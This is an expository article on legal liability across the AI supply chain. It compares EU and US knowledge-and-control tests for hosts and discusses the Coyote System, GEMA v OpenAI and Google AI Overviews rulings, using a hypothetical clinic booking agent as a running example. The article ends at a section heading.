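# Knowledge and control tests for dividing legal responsibility among AI model developers, fine-tuners and agent deployers

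## The AI supply chain and the tests of knowledge and control

AI liability is the area of law that determines who must pay for harm that an artificial intelligence system causes, and who must stop it. Several organisations are usually involved in such a system. A model developer trains the original model, setting the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds. A fine-tuner trains that model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its behaviour. An agent deployer (some bills say "operator") runs the resulting model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Courts and legislatures have only begun to divide responsibility among these parties. Since the late 1990s, however, they have been dividing responsibility for unlawful material on the internet between the people who put it there and the companies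 that store or carry it, relying mainly on two tests: what a company knew and how much control it had over what happened.

### One agent, three parties

Suppose a clinic lets an AI agent book its appointments. The agent runs on an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. A software firm has fine-tuned the model on several thousand booking conversations from medical practices and stored the changes as a LoRA, a small add-on file that alters the base model's output. The clinic buys the firm's product, connects it to a calendar and a messaging system, and instructs it to keep the calendar full. One evening a patient writes that her chest has felt tight since lunch. The agent offers her a routine appointment in three weeks, and she accepts. She has a heart attack that night.

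The fault could lie with any of the three parties. The base model may handle symptoms badly. The fine-tuning examples may all have ended in a booking, which weakened the model's tendency to send people with chest pain to an emergency room. Or the clinic may never have given the agent a way to pass a message to a nurse. What each party could have seen and done about the problem varies with the point in time.

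| | Before release | At deployment | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Sees its training data and test results. Can retrain the model, attach licence terms or hold the weights back. | Sees nothing of the clinic, whose copy runs on other people's machines. | Can publish a warning and a corrected version. Cannot recall or repair copies already in use. |
| Fine-tuner | Sees the base weights, though seldom the data behind them. Chooses the new training examples and can test the result. | Sees whatever error reports its contract provides for. Can ship updates while it maintains the product. | Can retrain or withdraw its add-on and alert its customers. |
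| Agent deployer | Sees the seller's documentation and any trial version. Can buy something else, or nothing. | Sees patients' messages and the agent's logs. Can limit its tools or require a nurse's approval. | Can switch the agent off within minutes. Cannot easily correct the model itself. |

If the developer kept the weights and ran the model on its own servers, it could filter the traffic, change the model for every customer at once and close the software firm's account. It permanently gives up those powers when it publishes the weights.

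Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a firm that modifies a model may lack the access it needs to spot the risks it has added, and that the original developer cannot foresee every modification. A modifier can add risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, and either can happen by accident. Their evidence includes a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. The software firm could do this by fine-tuning on harmless booking conversations. Williams and colleagues expect that lawmakers will have to make original developers guard against modification, but they warn that developers might respond by restricting useful changes along with dangerous ones.

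Agents widen the gap because their users can't predict every step they take. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which passes to the agent. The clinic asks for a full calendar and the agent works out the steps, some of which nobody at the clinic would have predicted. Reed and colleagues conclude that no party in the chain knows all the risks. Companies keep what they know about risks confidential, some never notice the risks they create, and some risks appear only once the components run together. Citing the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, they add that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. In the clinic example, these can easily belong to different parties. The developer may know that its model handles symptoms poorly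 but have no access to the clinic's copy, while the clinic could switch the agent off at any moment but doesn't know that it should.

This argument rests on legal doctrine and was written with funding from Microsoft. It can be taken too far, because people can prevent a particular harm without complete knowledge of the system. A receptionist who typed twenty invented messages into the agent before launch, including one about chest pain, would have had a good chance of finding the fault. Reed and colleagues would still leave primary responsibility with the regulated user and hold suppliers responsible according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

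The receptionist's missing test illustrates the difference between the law's two kinds of knowledge. A party has actual knowledge when it is aware of a specific unlawful item or act, for instance after somebody has sent it a notice. It has constructive knowledge when a court treats it as knowing something because a careful party in its place would have known it. Nobody at the clinic had actual knowledge of the fault. Whether the clinic had constructive knowledge depends on how much checking the law expects, and internet law and negligence law give quite different answers.

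### The hosting exemption in EU law

The European Union adopted its hosting exemption in Article 14 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and kept it in Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The exemption covers services that store information provided by users, at the users' request. The provider is not liable for that information as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content and, for damages claims, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A provider that learns of it keeps the exemption if it quickly removes the material or blocks access. According to van de Kerkhof's *To Host or Not to Host*, the 2022 Act is generally read as leaving the exemption unchanged, so the older judgments still guide its interpretation.

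The neutrality condition comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Google France* (2010), not from the text of Article 14. Louis Vuitton and other claimants objected that Google let advertisers buy trade-marked names as keywords, in Vuitton's case combined with words such as "imitation" and "copy". A recital to the directive described the exempt services as having "a mere technical, automatic and passive nature". The Court relied on this wording to hold that a provider falls outside the exemption if it plays an active role of a kind that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the information it stores. Recital 18 of the Digital Services Act now repeats that test. Charging for the service, setting the payment terms and matching an advertiser's keyword to a user's search were not enough to make Google's role active. Involvement in drafting the advertisements or choosing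 the keywords would be relevant, and the Court left the French courts to determine whether Google had been involved in either.

*L'Oréal v eBay* (2011, also on BAILII) drew the line between neutral and active a little more firmly. A marketplace may store offers, set its terms and take a commission while remaining neutral. If it helps a seller by optimising how particular offers appear or by promoting them, it plays an active role and loses the exemption for the data relating to those offers. eBay could therefore be active for one listing and neutral for the next. Fine-tuning has no equivalent distinction, because the software firm's choice of examples shapes every answer the agent gives, though the firm doesn't see any individual answer.

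The Court then held that even a neutral marketplace loses its exemption from damages if it was aware of facts from which "a diligent economic operator" should have recognised the illegality. The marketplace might learn those facts from its own investigation or from a notice, although a notice may be too vague or too poorly supported to count. WILMap's *L'Oréal SA and Others v. eBay International AG and Others*, an entry in a Stanford database, labels this constructive knowledge.

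*YouTube and Cyando* (2021, also on BAILII) showed how narrow this kind of constructive knowledge is. The Court had joined a claim against YouTube with one by the publisher Elsevier against Cyando, which operated the file-hosting service Uploaded. Elsevier alleged that between 90 and 96 per cent of the files available on Uploaded contained infringing material. Cyando answered that protected works accounted for only 1.1 per cent of the files people actually opened. The Court held that a host does not lose the exemption through a general awareness of infringement, so this dispute mattered less to the exemption than one might expect. Both actual knowledge and awareness of facts that make illegality apparent must concern specific illegal acts or material, partly because a host can remove only specific material. The Court also held that providing a search function and personalised recommendations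 does not amount to specific knowledge. Nor does scanning uploads for infringement make a host active, since hosts that fight infringement would otherwise lose protection.

EU legislators wrote much of this into the Digital Services Act and kept the ban on general monitoring duties, which is now in Article 8. The line of cases continues through the Court's 2026 ruling in *Coyote System*.

Together, these rules make a host responsible for conclusions it should have drawn from facts it knew, but not for facts it never looked for. Negligence law is more demanding because a court can ask what reasonable testing would have revealed. If the model developer never tested its model on medical messages, the hosting approach would treat it as lacking knowledge, but a negligence court might well find it careless.

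The exemption also fits the booking agent badly because it covers information from users, and recital 18 excludes information that comes from the provider itself. The agent composed its own reply to the patient. Pliauškaitė and Chaudhry observe in *AI and digital governance* that the EU did not draft the Digital Services Act with generative AI in mind, and the notice procedure supports this. Under Article 16, the host must make it easy for a complainant to give the exact electronic location of the offending item, such as a web address. A complainant who tells the developer that its model underrates chest pain has no stored item to locate, and no deletion would fix the problem. A website that stores the software firm's LoRA file for others to download is a much more natural host. For the developer, the fine-tuner and the clinic, the two tests matter mostly as a pattern that courts and legislators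 might copy.

Anyone copying it has to choose what control means. In recital 18, it means control over information. Article 6 also withdraws the exemption where the user acts under the provider's authority or control, and recital 23 gives the example of a marketplace that sets its traders' prices. This second kind is control over a person's conduct, and it resembles the relation between a clinic and its agent more than storing a video does.

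### Notice, red flags and control in US copyright law

The American counterpart is section 512(c) of the copyright act, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It applies only to copyright claims. Under govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a host that stores material for users must act quickly to remove it once the host has actual knowledge of infringement or becomes aware of facts that make infringement apparent. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls the second state of mind "red flag" knowledge. A proper takedown notice triggers the same duty, but a notice that falls well short of the statutory form generally does not count towards knowledge.

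Under a separate condition on control, the host loses protection if it earns money directly attributable to infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, considered how this condition relates to knowledge in *Viacom Int'l, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), a dispute over some 79,000 clips on YouTube. The trial judge had held that YouTube could not control an infringement unless it knew of the particular clip. The appeals court agreed that the knowledge condition requires awareness of specific infringements, but held that the control condition does not, because it would then add nothing to the knowledge condition. It also held that control must mean more than the power to take material down, because every host that obeys the statute has that power. The court sent the case back because a jury could reasonably find that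 YouTube had known of specific infringing clips.

American copyright law thus treats knowledge and control as separate grounds for losing the safe harbour, as this kind of protection is usually called. The European active-role test combines them, because activity matters there for the knowledge or control it brings. The American version is more informative for the AI supply chain, since a developer that dictated in detail how customers may use its hosted model might have control without knowing what any particular customer was doing. The mere power to shut off access would not be enough to establish control.

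Section 512 only limits liability, so courts took the basis for liability from two Supreme Court decisions on contributory liability, which is liability for helping or inducing another person's wrong. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its buyers were copying broadcasts. Sony knew generally that some buyers would infringe, but the Court declined to hold it liable for selling a machine with substantial lawful uses, and noted that Sony's contact with those buyers ended at the sale. A developer that publishes open weights is in much the same position.

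*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited that protection. The defendants distributed file-sharing software that also had lawful uses, but they had promoted it as a tool for infringement, and the Court held that a distributor with that aim is liable for its users' resulting infringement. Liability now depended more on the distributor's purpose than on its knowledge. The Court kept that focus in *Cox v. Sony* (2026), which requires either inducement or a service tailored to infringement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Neither decision governs a patient's injury claim, but both are relevant to one because they are the best-known American attempts to define when the supplier of a general-purpose tool is liable for how others use it.

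### Losing an immunity and incurring liability

Courts use tests of knowledge and control both to decide who loses an immunity and to decide who is liable in the first place. In *Reforming Intermediary Copyright Liability in China*, a dissertation comparing American, European and Chinese law, Xiao (2025) calls rules that establish liability "positive" and rules that grant immunity "negative", and finds that legislatures have mostly written negative rules. A court applying a negative rule checks whether the company met the statutory conditions, without weighing how much the company was at fault or how closely it was connected to the wrongdoer.

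Losing an immunity does not by itself create liability. Recital 17 of the Digital Services Act states that the exemptions are not a "positive basis" for holding a provider liable, and that other EU or national law must supply one. The Court of Justice had earlier reasoned the same way in *L'Oréal v eBay*. In the United States, the Second Circuit recounts, Congress chose "to leave current law in its evolving state" and created safe harbours alongside it. The internet provider Cox could not use its safe harbour at trial but still defeated the contributory liability claim in the Supreme Court. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes from that decision that failing the safe-harbour conditions has no bearing on liability.

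The judgment in *YouTube and Cyando* contains both uses, with a different threshold for each. On liability, the Court held that a platform can itself communicate protected works to the public when users upload them, if it ought to know in a general sense that users are infringing and fails to install the measures that a reasonably diligent operator would. The same can be true if it provides tools made specifically for illegal sharing or has a business model designed to encourage it. General knowledge was not enough, however, for a platform to lose its exemption from liability.

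The Court held that a platform that contributes to infringement beyond merely making its service available cannot rely on the exemption. Otherwise, those two holdings would seem to let a platform be liable because it had general knowledge but exempt because it lacked specific knowledge. The order of the questions matters because a court that starts with the exemption alone could excuse a platform that the Court of Justice would have held responsible.

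Article 6 does not stop courts from ordering an exempt provider to end or prevent an infringement. Before Cyando's case reached the Court of Justice, a German appeal court applied a national doctrine of "interferer" liability and held that Cyando had to ensure that infringements of three works stopped, but owed no damages for them.

If the patient shows that the software firm was too active to count as a host, she must still prove that the firm breached a duty of care and that the breach caused her injury. If strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) applies, she must still show that the law covers this product and this defect. An immunity, where one exists, would defeat her claim for damages even against a careless company.

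### Four questions for every case

Disputes over AI systems arise under copyright, personal injury, product safety and computer misuse law, and the same word can serve a different legal purpose in each. The disputes can be compared by asking four questions about each one.

1. Who could have prevented the harm, and by what power?
2. Who knew of the danger, or should have known?
3. At what moment does the law measure that knowledge and that power?
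4. What did the law make turn on the answer?

In the clinic's case, the first question has three correct answers, so it cannot settle much alone. The developer could have trained the model better, the software firm could have included conversations that ended in a call to an ambulance, and the clinic could have routed every mention of a symptom to a nurse. Recital 27 of the Digital Services Act offers one way to choose among such parties. Under it, orders to act should generally go to the provider with the technical and operational ability to deal with the specific item, which here would be the clinic. But the recital concerns stopping something unlawful that already exists. A rule for compensating a past injury might sensibly place responsibility further up the chain, on whoever could have removed the fault for every clinic at once.

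The answer to the second question depends on whether the law counts only what a party noticed or also what testing would have shown it. The fourth question covers a wide range of consequences. Knowledge or control may end a party's immunity, make it liable for damages, expose it to an order to stop, or determine its share of a loss among several defendants. Where joint and several liability applies, the patient can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. Those parties then have to divide the loss among themselves and bear the risk that one of them cannot pay.

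Open weights make the third question hard. Suppose a researcher wrote to the developer a month before the heart attack, warning that the model plays down chest pain. The letter is irrelevant if the law measures knowledge at release. If the law measures knowledge up to the moment of harm, the developer had actual knowledge of the fault, but only after it had lost the ability to change the clinic's copy and could do no more than publish a warning.

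## Hosted models in European courts: Coyote System and the Munich rulings

A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps the powers that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Between November 2025 and June 2026, European judges decided three cases that bear on the legal consequences of keeping those powers. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a service that warns drivers about roadside checks. That case did not involve generative AI, but it changed what control means under the hosting exemption. The Munich Regional Court I decided the other two, against OpenAI over song lyrics and against Google over the AI summaries in its search results.

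### Coyote System and control without awareness

Coyote System, a French company, runs a driving assistant that relays drivers' reports of roadside checks to other drivers. The French Highway Code allows the authorities to forbid such services from passing on information about checks where disclosure could interfere with investigations of serious crimes (Sousa 2026, *CJEU*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory). Coyote challenged the rules before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. It argued that they amounted to a general duty to monitor everything its users sent, which Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive bars member states from imposing.

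The CJEU's Grand Chamber joined this dispute with a challenge by WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, which run pornographic websites. France wanted those sites to verify visitors' ages. That half of the judgment concerns when one member state may regulate a website established in another. According to the Court's press release, *Information society services* (2026), France may do so for specific services on grounds such as the protection of minors. Except in urgent cases, it must first notify the European Commission and ask the home state to act.

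The French court had not asked about the hosting exemption. The CJEU considered it anyway because the French court's question about monitoring was based on the assumption that Coyote was a host, as Church (2026) notes in *The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, a commentary for the law firm Linklaters. Coyote did more than store drivers' reports. According to the law firm De Bandt, its algorithm combined them, filtered out those not confirmed as reliable and generated the traffic information that other drivers received.

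*Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026), by another law firm, Simkins, sets out the Court's reasoning. A host must be neutral, and either knowledge or control ends its neutrality. Under paragraph 112, a provider controls information if it uses an algorithm, for its own benefit or its service's, to decide whether, how and in what order other users receive that information. In paragraph 110 the Court held that an operator that controls stored information loses the exemption "even if it does not become aware of that information" because the processing is automated. Under paragraph 111, a provider that has used an algorithm to fix in advance the conditions under which information may or may not go out cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody later steps in to promote, modify or delete a particular item.

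Paragraph 122 applies this to Coyote's argument about monitoring. Only a provider that qualifies for an exemption can rely on the ban on general monitoring duties.

Earlier judgments depended mostly on knowledge, and a host could argue, as in *YouTube and Cyando*, that it did not know of the specific files. That argument does not protect a provider in Coyote's position, which may know nothing about any single alert and still fall outside the exemption because of how its engineers wrote the sorting rules. The relevant moment is therefore when the system is designed, well before the unlawful item exists. This is the most important part of the judgment for AI, because a model developer also settles much of a system's behaviour in advance and then lets it run unattended.

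The new rule also brings EU law closer to American copyright law, where the court in *Viacom* had already treated control and knowledge as separate questions. That court required more than the power to take material down before it would find control, while the CJEU looks at who set the conditions of distribution.

The judgment can be read more narrowly for two reasons. First, De Bandt points out that the CJEU left the French court to decide whether Coyote's algorithm in fact amounted to control. Second, the outcome did not depend on that question, because France could forbid the alerts even if Coyote was a true host. According to Osborne Clarke, also a law firm, such a ban is allowed only if the prohibited information is defined narrowly enough for software to identify it without an independent assessment of everything stored.

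A file host may keep the exemption when its algorithms categorise and index material to make it easier to find, so it can presumably still sort uploads by date or subject. Church fears that a host might lose the exemption by using any automatic recommender or moderation system. His fear is less convincing for moderation, because the CJEU held in *YouTube and Cyando* that scanning uploads for infringement does not make a host active. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) adds that Article 7 of the Digital Services Act protects providers that search for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Platforms that recommend content may point to recital 22 of the same Act, which repeats the Court's earlier view of search functions and recommendations. But that recital deals with knowledge, and a provider can now lose the exemption even without knowledge.

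The judgment interprets the 2000 directive because the French court had referred questions about it. The Irish Examiner's *EU Court of Justice ruling may have just radically changed social media* observes that the judges do not mention the Digital Services Act. Church sees no obvious reason why the Act would lead to a different result, since its recital 18 also makes knowledge "or" control enough to lose the exemption. He thinks the CJEU might still decide differently because the Act imposed many new duties on platforms in return for the exemption, including risk assessments for the largest. The near-identical wording makes that outcome less likely.

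A month later the Court repeated its rule in *AGCOM*. AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, had fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos that promoted online gambling. Before agreeing to share advertising revenue with the videos' creator, Google had reviewed the channel's theme, its most viewed or newest videos and their metadata. According to the CJEU's press release, *Multimedia platforms* (2026), this review gave Google specific knowledge of the essential content of a set of videos, so it could not claim to be a neutral intermediary for them. A footnote restates the *Coyote System* rule on control by algorithm. The Italian court must still verify whether Google could reasonably have been unaware that the channel was mainly about gambling. A model developer that vets a business customer's product before granting access would face a similar argument, although *AGCOM* concerned only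 videos.

Church reports that in the earlier *Russmedia* judgment, the Court held that the hosting exemption does not apply to liability under EU data protection law. The operator of an online marketplace is generally a joint controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements, and may need to review the advertisements before publishing them.

### The dispute over what counts as control

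The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) that the Court has interpreted control too broadly. Every host has some control over its users' content, so the exemption would protect almost nobody if any such control were enough to lose it. In the group's view, a platform should lose protection only for control over the content itself, not over how it appears. EFF describes the control that matters as "intellectual control of that content", a phrase from an Advocate General, the adviser who gives the CJEU an opinion before the judges rule. EFF also relies on the judgment in *YouTube and Cyando*, where the Court assumed that a platform could generally be a host even though it ranked and recommended videos.

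Another argument comes from the legislative history of the Digital Services Act. During the negotiations, legislators rejected proposals to withdraw the exemption from platforms that optimise, classify or promote content, and chose instead to regulate recommender systems through separate duties. EFF fears that platforms unsure of their protection will monitor their users and delete lawful posts to be safe.

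The legislative history supports EFF more strongly than the case law does. It is hard to rebut, and the Court did not try to rebut it. On the case law, EFF concedes that *YouTube and Cyando* was mainly about knowledge. The CJEU had also treated presentation as relevant before, holding in *L'Oréal v eBay* that a marketplace plays an active role when it optimises the presentation of particular offers.

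A commentary from Edge Hill University distinguishes storing extreme material from repeatedly pushing it to users because it drives engagement. It adds that claimants would still have to prove liability and harm. In a defamation case, Church expects this will often depend on whether national law treats the platform as the publisher. But a platform that has to defend each claim on its merits has good reason to delete a post as soon as somebody complains, so the commentary doesn't resolve EFF's worry about lawful speech.

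The ruling may also depend more on the facts of the case than the Court's general language suggests. Advocate General Szpunar thought that Coyote's algorithm generated a new body of information rather than merely relaying users' reports. EFF suspects that the specific nature of the service influenced the judges, although they did not mention this distinction. If a court confined *Coyote System* to services of that kind, many social networks would fall outside it, but an AI company would not, because its product also turns other people's information into something new. EFF's preferred test would not help an AI company much either, because it depends on who controls the information itself and makes it their own. A Munich court applied almost the same test to Google.

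### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German collecting society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American, over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) sets out the facts in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). OpenAI had trained its models 4 and 4o on data that included the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what the words of a song were or how the first verse went, and it answered with altered versions of the lyrics. No web search took place, so the answers had to come from the model.

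OpenAI's defences concerned both knowledge and control. The company argued that its models stored no particular text, only patterns learned from the training data as a whole. It said that an operator does not know in advance what a model will produce, and that the user makes the copy because the user's prompt determines the content and starts the process. It asked for the allowances that courts have made for search engines and platforms. It also accused GEMA of provoking the answers by repeating its prompts and setting up custom agents whose instructions described them as experts on song lyrics. It added that no known method could make a trained model unlearn one specific text.

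On 11 November 2025 the court decided largely for GEMA. The headnotes give two separate grounds. First, lyrics that a model has memorised are a copy under German copyright law, even though they are broken up into parameters and nobody can isolate a record that contains them. The exception for text and data mining covers copies made in preparing training data, but not copies memorised in the model. Second, the operators are liable for the outputs because they have *Tatherrschaft*, roughly control over the act. A user who provokes an output can take over that control. Thyagarajan stresses in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that entering a simple prompt is not enough to do so.

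The court ordered both companies to stop the infringements, disclose their revenue from them and pay damages. It dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

The Munich judges looked for a different kind of control from the CJEU in *Coyote System*. They asked who committed the act of copying, whereas the CJEU asked who set the conditions under which other people's information was transmitted. GEMA had argued that OpenAI determined the outputs by selecting the training texts, designing the training and choosing whether to install filters. A company uses some of those powers before release and keeps others for as long as it runs the service, so one that hosts its own model cannot easily say that it lost control.

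Knowledge of a specific infringement mattered much less. GEMA wrote to OpenAI's parent company about its reservation of rights in December 2023 and sent a formal warning in November 2024. The American company must nevertheless account for its infringements from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, and the damages are based on that account. OpenAI had argued that it was not at fault, but the court disagreed, since it awarded damages. A host protected by Article 6 would not have been liable for the period before a notice arrived.

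The line between a simple prompt and a provocation will be hard to draw. The court's order covers answers from the custom agents, so the court evidently did not think that telling an agent it knows every song lyric was enough to shift control to the user. It would be harder to decide who had control if a user pasted in half a verse and pressed the model to continue word for word.

The ruling is not final. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists it as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ruling concerns only the nine songs, and that the judges mentioned a Hungarian case before the CJEU, C-250/25, in which that court would clarify the questions of interpretation. GEMA had asked the judges to suspend the proceedings and refer their own questions to the CJEU, but they ruled without doing so.

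### Google's AI Overviews

Six months later, on 28 May 2026, another chamber of the same court ruled in a case about false statements rather than copying (LG München I, 2026). In January 2026 someone had searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes and displays with the search results, began with "Yes". It described subscription traps and unanswered complaints, and it linked the publisher and a related company to unrelated businesses. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else.

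The publishers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time the case was heard, the search returned different summaries that included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

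Google presented itself as a search engine that automatically displays other people's information. That would make it at most an indirect "interferer", the category of German law that had also been applied to Cyando, and it would have to act only after being told of an obvious violation. Google denied that the publishers' complaints had met that standard. It also cited bad customer reviews as evidence that the statements had a basis, and argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links.

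The court held Google directly responsible because the overview was Google's own content. Google's AI had written the answer in its own words, organized it under its own headings and added advice on what to do. Most importantly, the overview contained claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence it and its algorithms. The links did not change the result, because a reader's ability to discover that a statement is false does not normally excuse the person who made it.

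German courts have been lenient with search engines for two reasons, and the judges found that neither applied to Google's AI summaries. A search engine cannot contact whoever wrote each page it lists, but Google could compare its own summary with the pages behind it. And people need search results to use the internet at all, whereas they can manage without AI summaries. The court added that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false statements. It reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, many victims of less obvious falsehoods would have nobody to hold responsible. Google was clearly the party that could have prevented the harm in this case, whereas three parties could have done so in the example of the clinic's booking agent.

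The judges were more cautious about knowledge. An injunction against an interferer requires no fault, but they accepted that a duty to check an overview might arise only after somebody reports a problem. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had reported the problem twice. However, they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. The ruling therefore leaves open whether Google is responsible for a false overview that nobody has reported, which is probably the most important question for its business.

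The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did so even though the original texts had disappeared, because Google had not given a binding undertaking and its algorithms might produce the same claims again. The publishers lost on two statements. One did not appear in the overviews at all. The other, that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The court awarded no damages because these were interim injunction proceedings.

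Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as far from ordinary. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks the theory is correct. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he contrasts a telephone company, which carries words without choosing them, with a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. He likens the overviews to the newspaper because the AI rewrites its sources. He also thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature. Tests found errors in about 10 per cent of overviews, and Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, which by his arithmetic makes 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces an overview. But even a small fraction of that number would be too many for people to review, so Google would have to control errors through how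 it builds and filters the system.

Google told The Decoder that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but the court had found that the overview in this case did not. Google has said it will appeal, according to Deutsche Welle's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, so this ruling is not final either.

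### Why the hosting exemption drops out

Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Coyote System* describes all of the directive's exemptions for intermediaries as covering "information originating from users of their services" (CJEU). A court therefore has to decide whose information is at issue before it can consider neutrality, notice or speedy removal. After the Munich judges classed the overview as Google's own statement, they rejected Article 6 in one sentence because Google was not acting merely as a host.

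Control still matters after that, but courts then use it to help decide whether a statement or a copy is attributable to the company, as they did in both Munich rulings. Ordinary national law governs the remaining questions.

*Coyote System* gives claimants a second argument against the exemption. Even if the appeal court decided that an overview is only a digest of other people's pages, and treated those pages as information that Google stores for users, Google's algorithm would still determine which parts appear, how and in what order. On the CJEU's reasoning, that would be control, and the exemption would fail. This is an inference, since no court in the cases discussed here has yet combined the two lines of reasoning in this way.

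In the student thesis *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), Ershad Tavanadoost doubts that the old categories are adequate. Generative services pass on, process and create information all at once, so she proposes a new legal class of "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries". The Munich judges decided their cases without such a class, but those cases were fairly straightforward. If a user pastes in a libellous letter and asks a chatbot to translate it, the model only rewords the user's accusation. The theory that output is the provider's own statement fits that case badly. The exception for provoked outputs in *GEMA v OpenAI* might resolve the problem, although the court developed it for copyright.

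### A chat service, a model host and a weights repository

OpenAI and Google each built a model, ran it and offered it to the public, so the Munich court did not have to decide which of those roles made them responsible. When different companies fill those roles, lawyers can argue from the rulings only by analogy.

**A chat service that runs its own model** is the easy case. *GEMA v OpenAI* held directly that such a company is responsible for copyright infringement in its answers to simple prompts, subject to the appeal. Responsibility for defamation is an inference from the AI Overviews ruling, and the analogy is slightly imperfect. An answer that a chatbot generates from its weights is at least as much in its own words as an overview is. But there may be no web page against which the company could check the answer, and the court relied on Google's ability to do that. The exemption could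 still cover a small part of the service. ChatGPT stores conversations and lets users share them through public links. The user's messages on such a page look like hosted information, but the model's replies do not.

**A company that only runs someone else's model on its servers** could have different legal responsibilities depending on who chooses the model and offers it to the public. If the company just rents out machines, and a customer uploads the weights and builds a product on them, it could plausibly claim the exemption for storing user-supplied information until it learns of something unlawful. The customer would then be offering the output to the public. If the company selects a model itself and sells access under its own name, it resembles the operator to which the Munich court attributed control. It can filter answers, adjust their randomness and replace the model. However, it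 did not train the model, so the court's statement that "only" Google could influence the algorithms would not be true of it.

Copyright is another source of legal risk for such a company. According to HLC, the Munich court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. If weights that have memorised a song are a copy of it, anyone who keeps those weights on a server in Frankfurt also has a copy, whether or not they know the song is in them. This follows from the court's reasoning on memorisation, but the court did not rule on independent hosts.

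It is less certain whether a host loses its protection by adding a safety filter. A filter that blocks some answers determines whether information goes out, which comes close to the wording of paragraph 112. But Article 7 of the Digital Services Act and the CJEU's earlier tolerance of scanning suggest that the host would keep its protection. So does the condition that the provider act in its own interest or that of its service, if courts take it seriously. If adding a filter removed the protection, hosts would be legally safer without one, which would discourage them from preventing harm.

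In the clinic's case, the software firm's hosting company probably only supplied machines. Under the AI Overviews ruling's reasoning, the clinic is the most likely speaker, because it introduced the agent and offered it to patients. Yet the clinic could not change the model's weights. The court relied on both offering the AI and influencing it, and gave no guidance on which should prevail when different companies do each.

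**A repository that stores weights for others to download** has the best claim to the exemption. Other people supply the files, and search functions and subject tags are the kind of indexing that does not forfeit the exemption under *Coyote System*. A front page that promotes "trending" models by algorithm is riskier, because the repository then decides which files people see first. Even then, it would control the distribution of a file but not what the model produces on someone else's computer, so losing the exemption would expose it mainly to claims about the file itself. Sites devoted to user-made variants of image models raise further issues, since they may do much more to shape what people create.

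*GEMA v OpenAI* makes legal claims over a model file more realistic. If weights can be an infringing copy, a songwriter can send the repository a notice with the exact address of the model's page, and the repository must remove the file quickly or lose its protection from liability. The notice procedure would then work much as its drafters intended. It would still not help the patient with chest pain, because weights that handle a symptom badly are not unlawful content.

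If the higher court in Munich finds on appeal that a model holds no copy of the lyrics, the copyright risk to repositories and independent hosts largely disappears. OpenAI could still be liable for the lyrics that ChatGPT displays, because its control over the output was a separate ground for liability.

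## Upstream suppliers in US courts: Cox v. Sony and Garcia v. Character Technologies

The Munich court attributed AI output to the company that offered it to the public. American plaintiffs have also tried to hold companies further up the supply chain liable for what others did with their services. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music, and lost in the Supreme Court in March 2026. A mother in Florida sued Google over a chatbot app that another company ran, allegedly with Google's technology, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead.

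### Notices and intent in Cox v. Sony

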